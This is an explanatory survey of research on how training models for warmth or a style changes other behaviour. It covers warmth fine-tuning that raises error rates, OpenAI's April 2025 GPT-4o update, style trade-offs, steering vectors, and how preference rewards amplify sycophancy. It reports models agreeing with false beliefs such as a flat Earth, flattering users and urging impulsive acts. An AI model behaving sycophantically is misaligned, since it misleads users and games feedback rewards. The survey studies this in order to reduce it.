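In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style. They instructed it to preserve every factual detail while adding empathy, reassurance and the informal tone of a trusted friend. These instructions appear in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers checked the changes by comparing 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals.

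They trained five models on the new replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small, Qwen and GPT-4o. Each model then answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. (The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which probably describes particular models and conditions, since the averages are lower.)

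The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what the user added to the question:

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

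In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right.

### Was it the warmth or the extra training?

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

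In the most informative control, three of the models were trained on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also reduced accuracy, but by less and not as consistently.

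Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the cold control leaves out an important comparison, training on the original replies with no change of tone. They made this comparison with 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, across three of the tests Ibrahim and colleagues used (general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine).

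| Model | Trained on the original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 9.0 | 5.3 |

On these figures, most of the damage came from training on ShareGPT, whatever the style of the replies. But the two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues gave the cold training only to their larger models. Shi and colleagues also made two of the three tests multiple-choice, which gives a model less room to soften an answer than free text does. The cold style may also have protected accuracy, because cold replies are meant to be direct. Settling the matter would require training the larger models on the original replies.

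### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how memory was used and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company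 blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the update based on the users' reactions. User ratings had helped to cause the problem during training, and OpenAI also used them as part of its evidence that the model was ready.

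By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. It then committed to testing for sycophancy, blocking releases over personality problems even when the metrics are good, and giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

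### Side effects of ordinary requests

Smaller side effects are common. For example, Smith and colleagues' chatbot seemed less human when it had a style to follow. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 style words that developers often put in prompts, such as "friendly", "concise" and "expert". Three models answered the same messages with and without each word, and a judge model compared the two replies on all 12 qualities. When the prompt asked for a concise reply, the judge model rated that reply as more expert only 25.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

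The effects were not always symmetrical. Asking for expertise made replies seem more efficient, but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert. The researchers then took several pairs of qualities in which asking for the first had weakened the second, and asked for both together. The table shows how often the judge preferred the styled reply to the plain one on each quality.

| Styles | First quality, first style requested | First quality, both requested | Second quality, first style requested | Second quality, both requested |
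|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, expert | 81% | 48% | 28% | 71% |
| Efficient, helpful | 53% | 39% | 29% | 95% |
| Engaging, impartial | 98% | 99% | 30% | 48% |
| Polite, efficient | 70% | 98% | 44% | 64% |

Naming the second quality always improved that quality, but in the first two pairs it also cancelled the style the developer wanted. Length probably explains part of this, since a longer reply has more room to show expertise. The judge, a small model called Qwen3-8B, may also have rated replies as more expert simply because they were longer.

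Length mattered even more in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026). Han trained a model on 519 short, plain replies to stop it from writing long lists. The median reply fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. On questions about investments, the model also became about 22 percentage points less likely to include warnings, for example that the customer could lose money. When Han had both versions write replies of the same length, the difference was only 3 to 5 points for replies of 400 characters or more, and close to zero for replies of 200 or fewer. The model could still write the warnings but had less room for them. Han could not confirm from the stored records which version had produced each of these replies, so the figures need some caution.

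Changing one quality of a text's wording can also change another. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 had to make a text more formal but easier to read. It used longer words, which made the text more formal but harder to read. After reinforcement learning, the model still used longer words but offset them with shorter sentences.

### Why attributes change together

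One possible cause is that the attributes occur together in the training data. People comforting a friend often avoid contradicting them, so a model that learns to sound comforting may also learn not to contradict people. The model may then represent the two attributes with similar directions in its activations. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, moving the activations one unit against the first also moves them 0.8 units against the second.

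Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found this kind of overlap in Llama 2. Steering against sycophancy lowered the model's sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0, but also its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding a warmth vector at the same time raised warmth only to 30.0. A method designed to separate the two directions raised warmth to about 43, with sycophancy at 51.5.

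A steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy can also reduce agreement in general. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), such steering made a model 20% less likely to affirm established facts, such as that the Earth is round.

The other possible cause is a reward or label that covers more than the developer intended. A user may give a reply a thumbs-up because it was correct or because it was flattering. The instructions for warm rewriting were similarly ambiguous. They asked GPT-4o to validate users' feelings, and a model trained on the rewrites could learn to validate users' beliefs as well.

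Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a reward can magnify such a bias. As shown earlier, optimal training multiplies each reply's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the KL penalty. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model gives agreement one point more than correction. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.7, so the model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 0.5, it agrees 65% of the time. If the model had started at 1%, training with β = 1 would raise that only to 2.7%, so a model that is already sure of its facts is much less affected.

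To see how often reward models favour agreeing with a false belief over correcting it, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many questions that contained such a belief. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

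Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found more evidence that the training data is the cause. They measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. After instruction tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The datasets that most strongly activated the models' sycophancy direction all came from instruction tuning and tended to contain words such as "glad" and "pleased".

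This does not rule out rewards, because other models had written much of the instruction data. Those models had been through preference training themselves and could have passed on its effects. The warmth experiment has the same problem because, although it used no reward, it started from finished chat models.

A clearer test would vary the data and the reward separately. If the data are responsible, a model without preference training should become more sycophantic after learning from warm text written by people, and the increase should be smaller if that text includes warm disagreement. If the reward is responsible, correcting it should prevent the increase even when the data stay the same. Both could contribute.

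### Limiting the damage

Shi and colleagues tried matching the tone to the task. They collected 4,803 training examples and had GPT-4o write direct answers to mathematics questions, firm ones to users seeking agreement, professional ones on medicine and warm ones for emotional support. For comparison, it also answered the same prompts warmly throughout. One test measured honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicted the beliefs it otherwise expressed:

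| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Since the prompts were identical, this is better evidence that warmth itself makes models worse, at least in honesty. The test has only 125 questions, though, so the difference for DeepSeek could be due to chance. When the tone was matched, Llama's score for writing code fell from 43% to 32%, and it still sided with the user on more than 90% of the sycophancy questions.

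When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply, its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. A more selective instruction, to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, avoided the loss without any training.

Developers can also change the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that subtracting a suitable penalty for agreeing with false beliefs stops training from increasing sycophancy, while changing the trained model as little as possible in other respects. In the example above, the penalty would be one point. They did not test this method, which requires a program that reliably detects agreement, including implied agreement.

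Missing content may be easier to restore. Han trained the Korean model on 1,076 more replies that included the investment warnings. The share of replies with warnings rose by 60 to 82 percentage points at every length tested, and the replies stayed short. But the extra training also undid part of the style change. The style training had cut the share of formal sentence endings from 94% to 51%, and the extra training raised it back to 90%.

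The simplest way to limit the side effects of steering is to steer less strongly. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven measures of side effects and found that the damage generally grew with steering strength. No steering method balanced control and side effects better overall than a written instruction. Persona vectors can also help before training by flagging examples likely to introduce an unwanted trait.

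### Controls that work in reverse

A control that makes replies politer can often make them ruder too, as Niu and Bansal's politeness score did, but the effect may not be equally strong in both directions. Yang and colleagues steered their three models toward and away from sycophancy on 20 prompts about plausible but mistaken beliefs. Adding the sycophancy vector raised SmolLM3's score from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100, while subtracting it lowered the score only to 16.8. In OLMo 3, adding the vector made almost no difference, but subtracting it lowered the score from 27.2 to 16.2.

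A company that offers a politeness setting can restrict it to polite values. If the company also publishes the model's weights, anyone who runs the model can remove the restriction.
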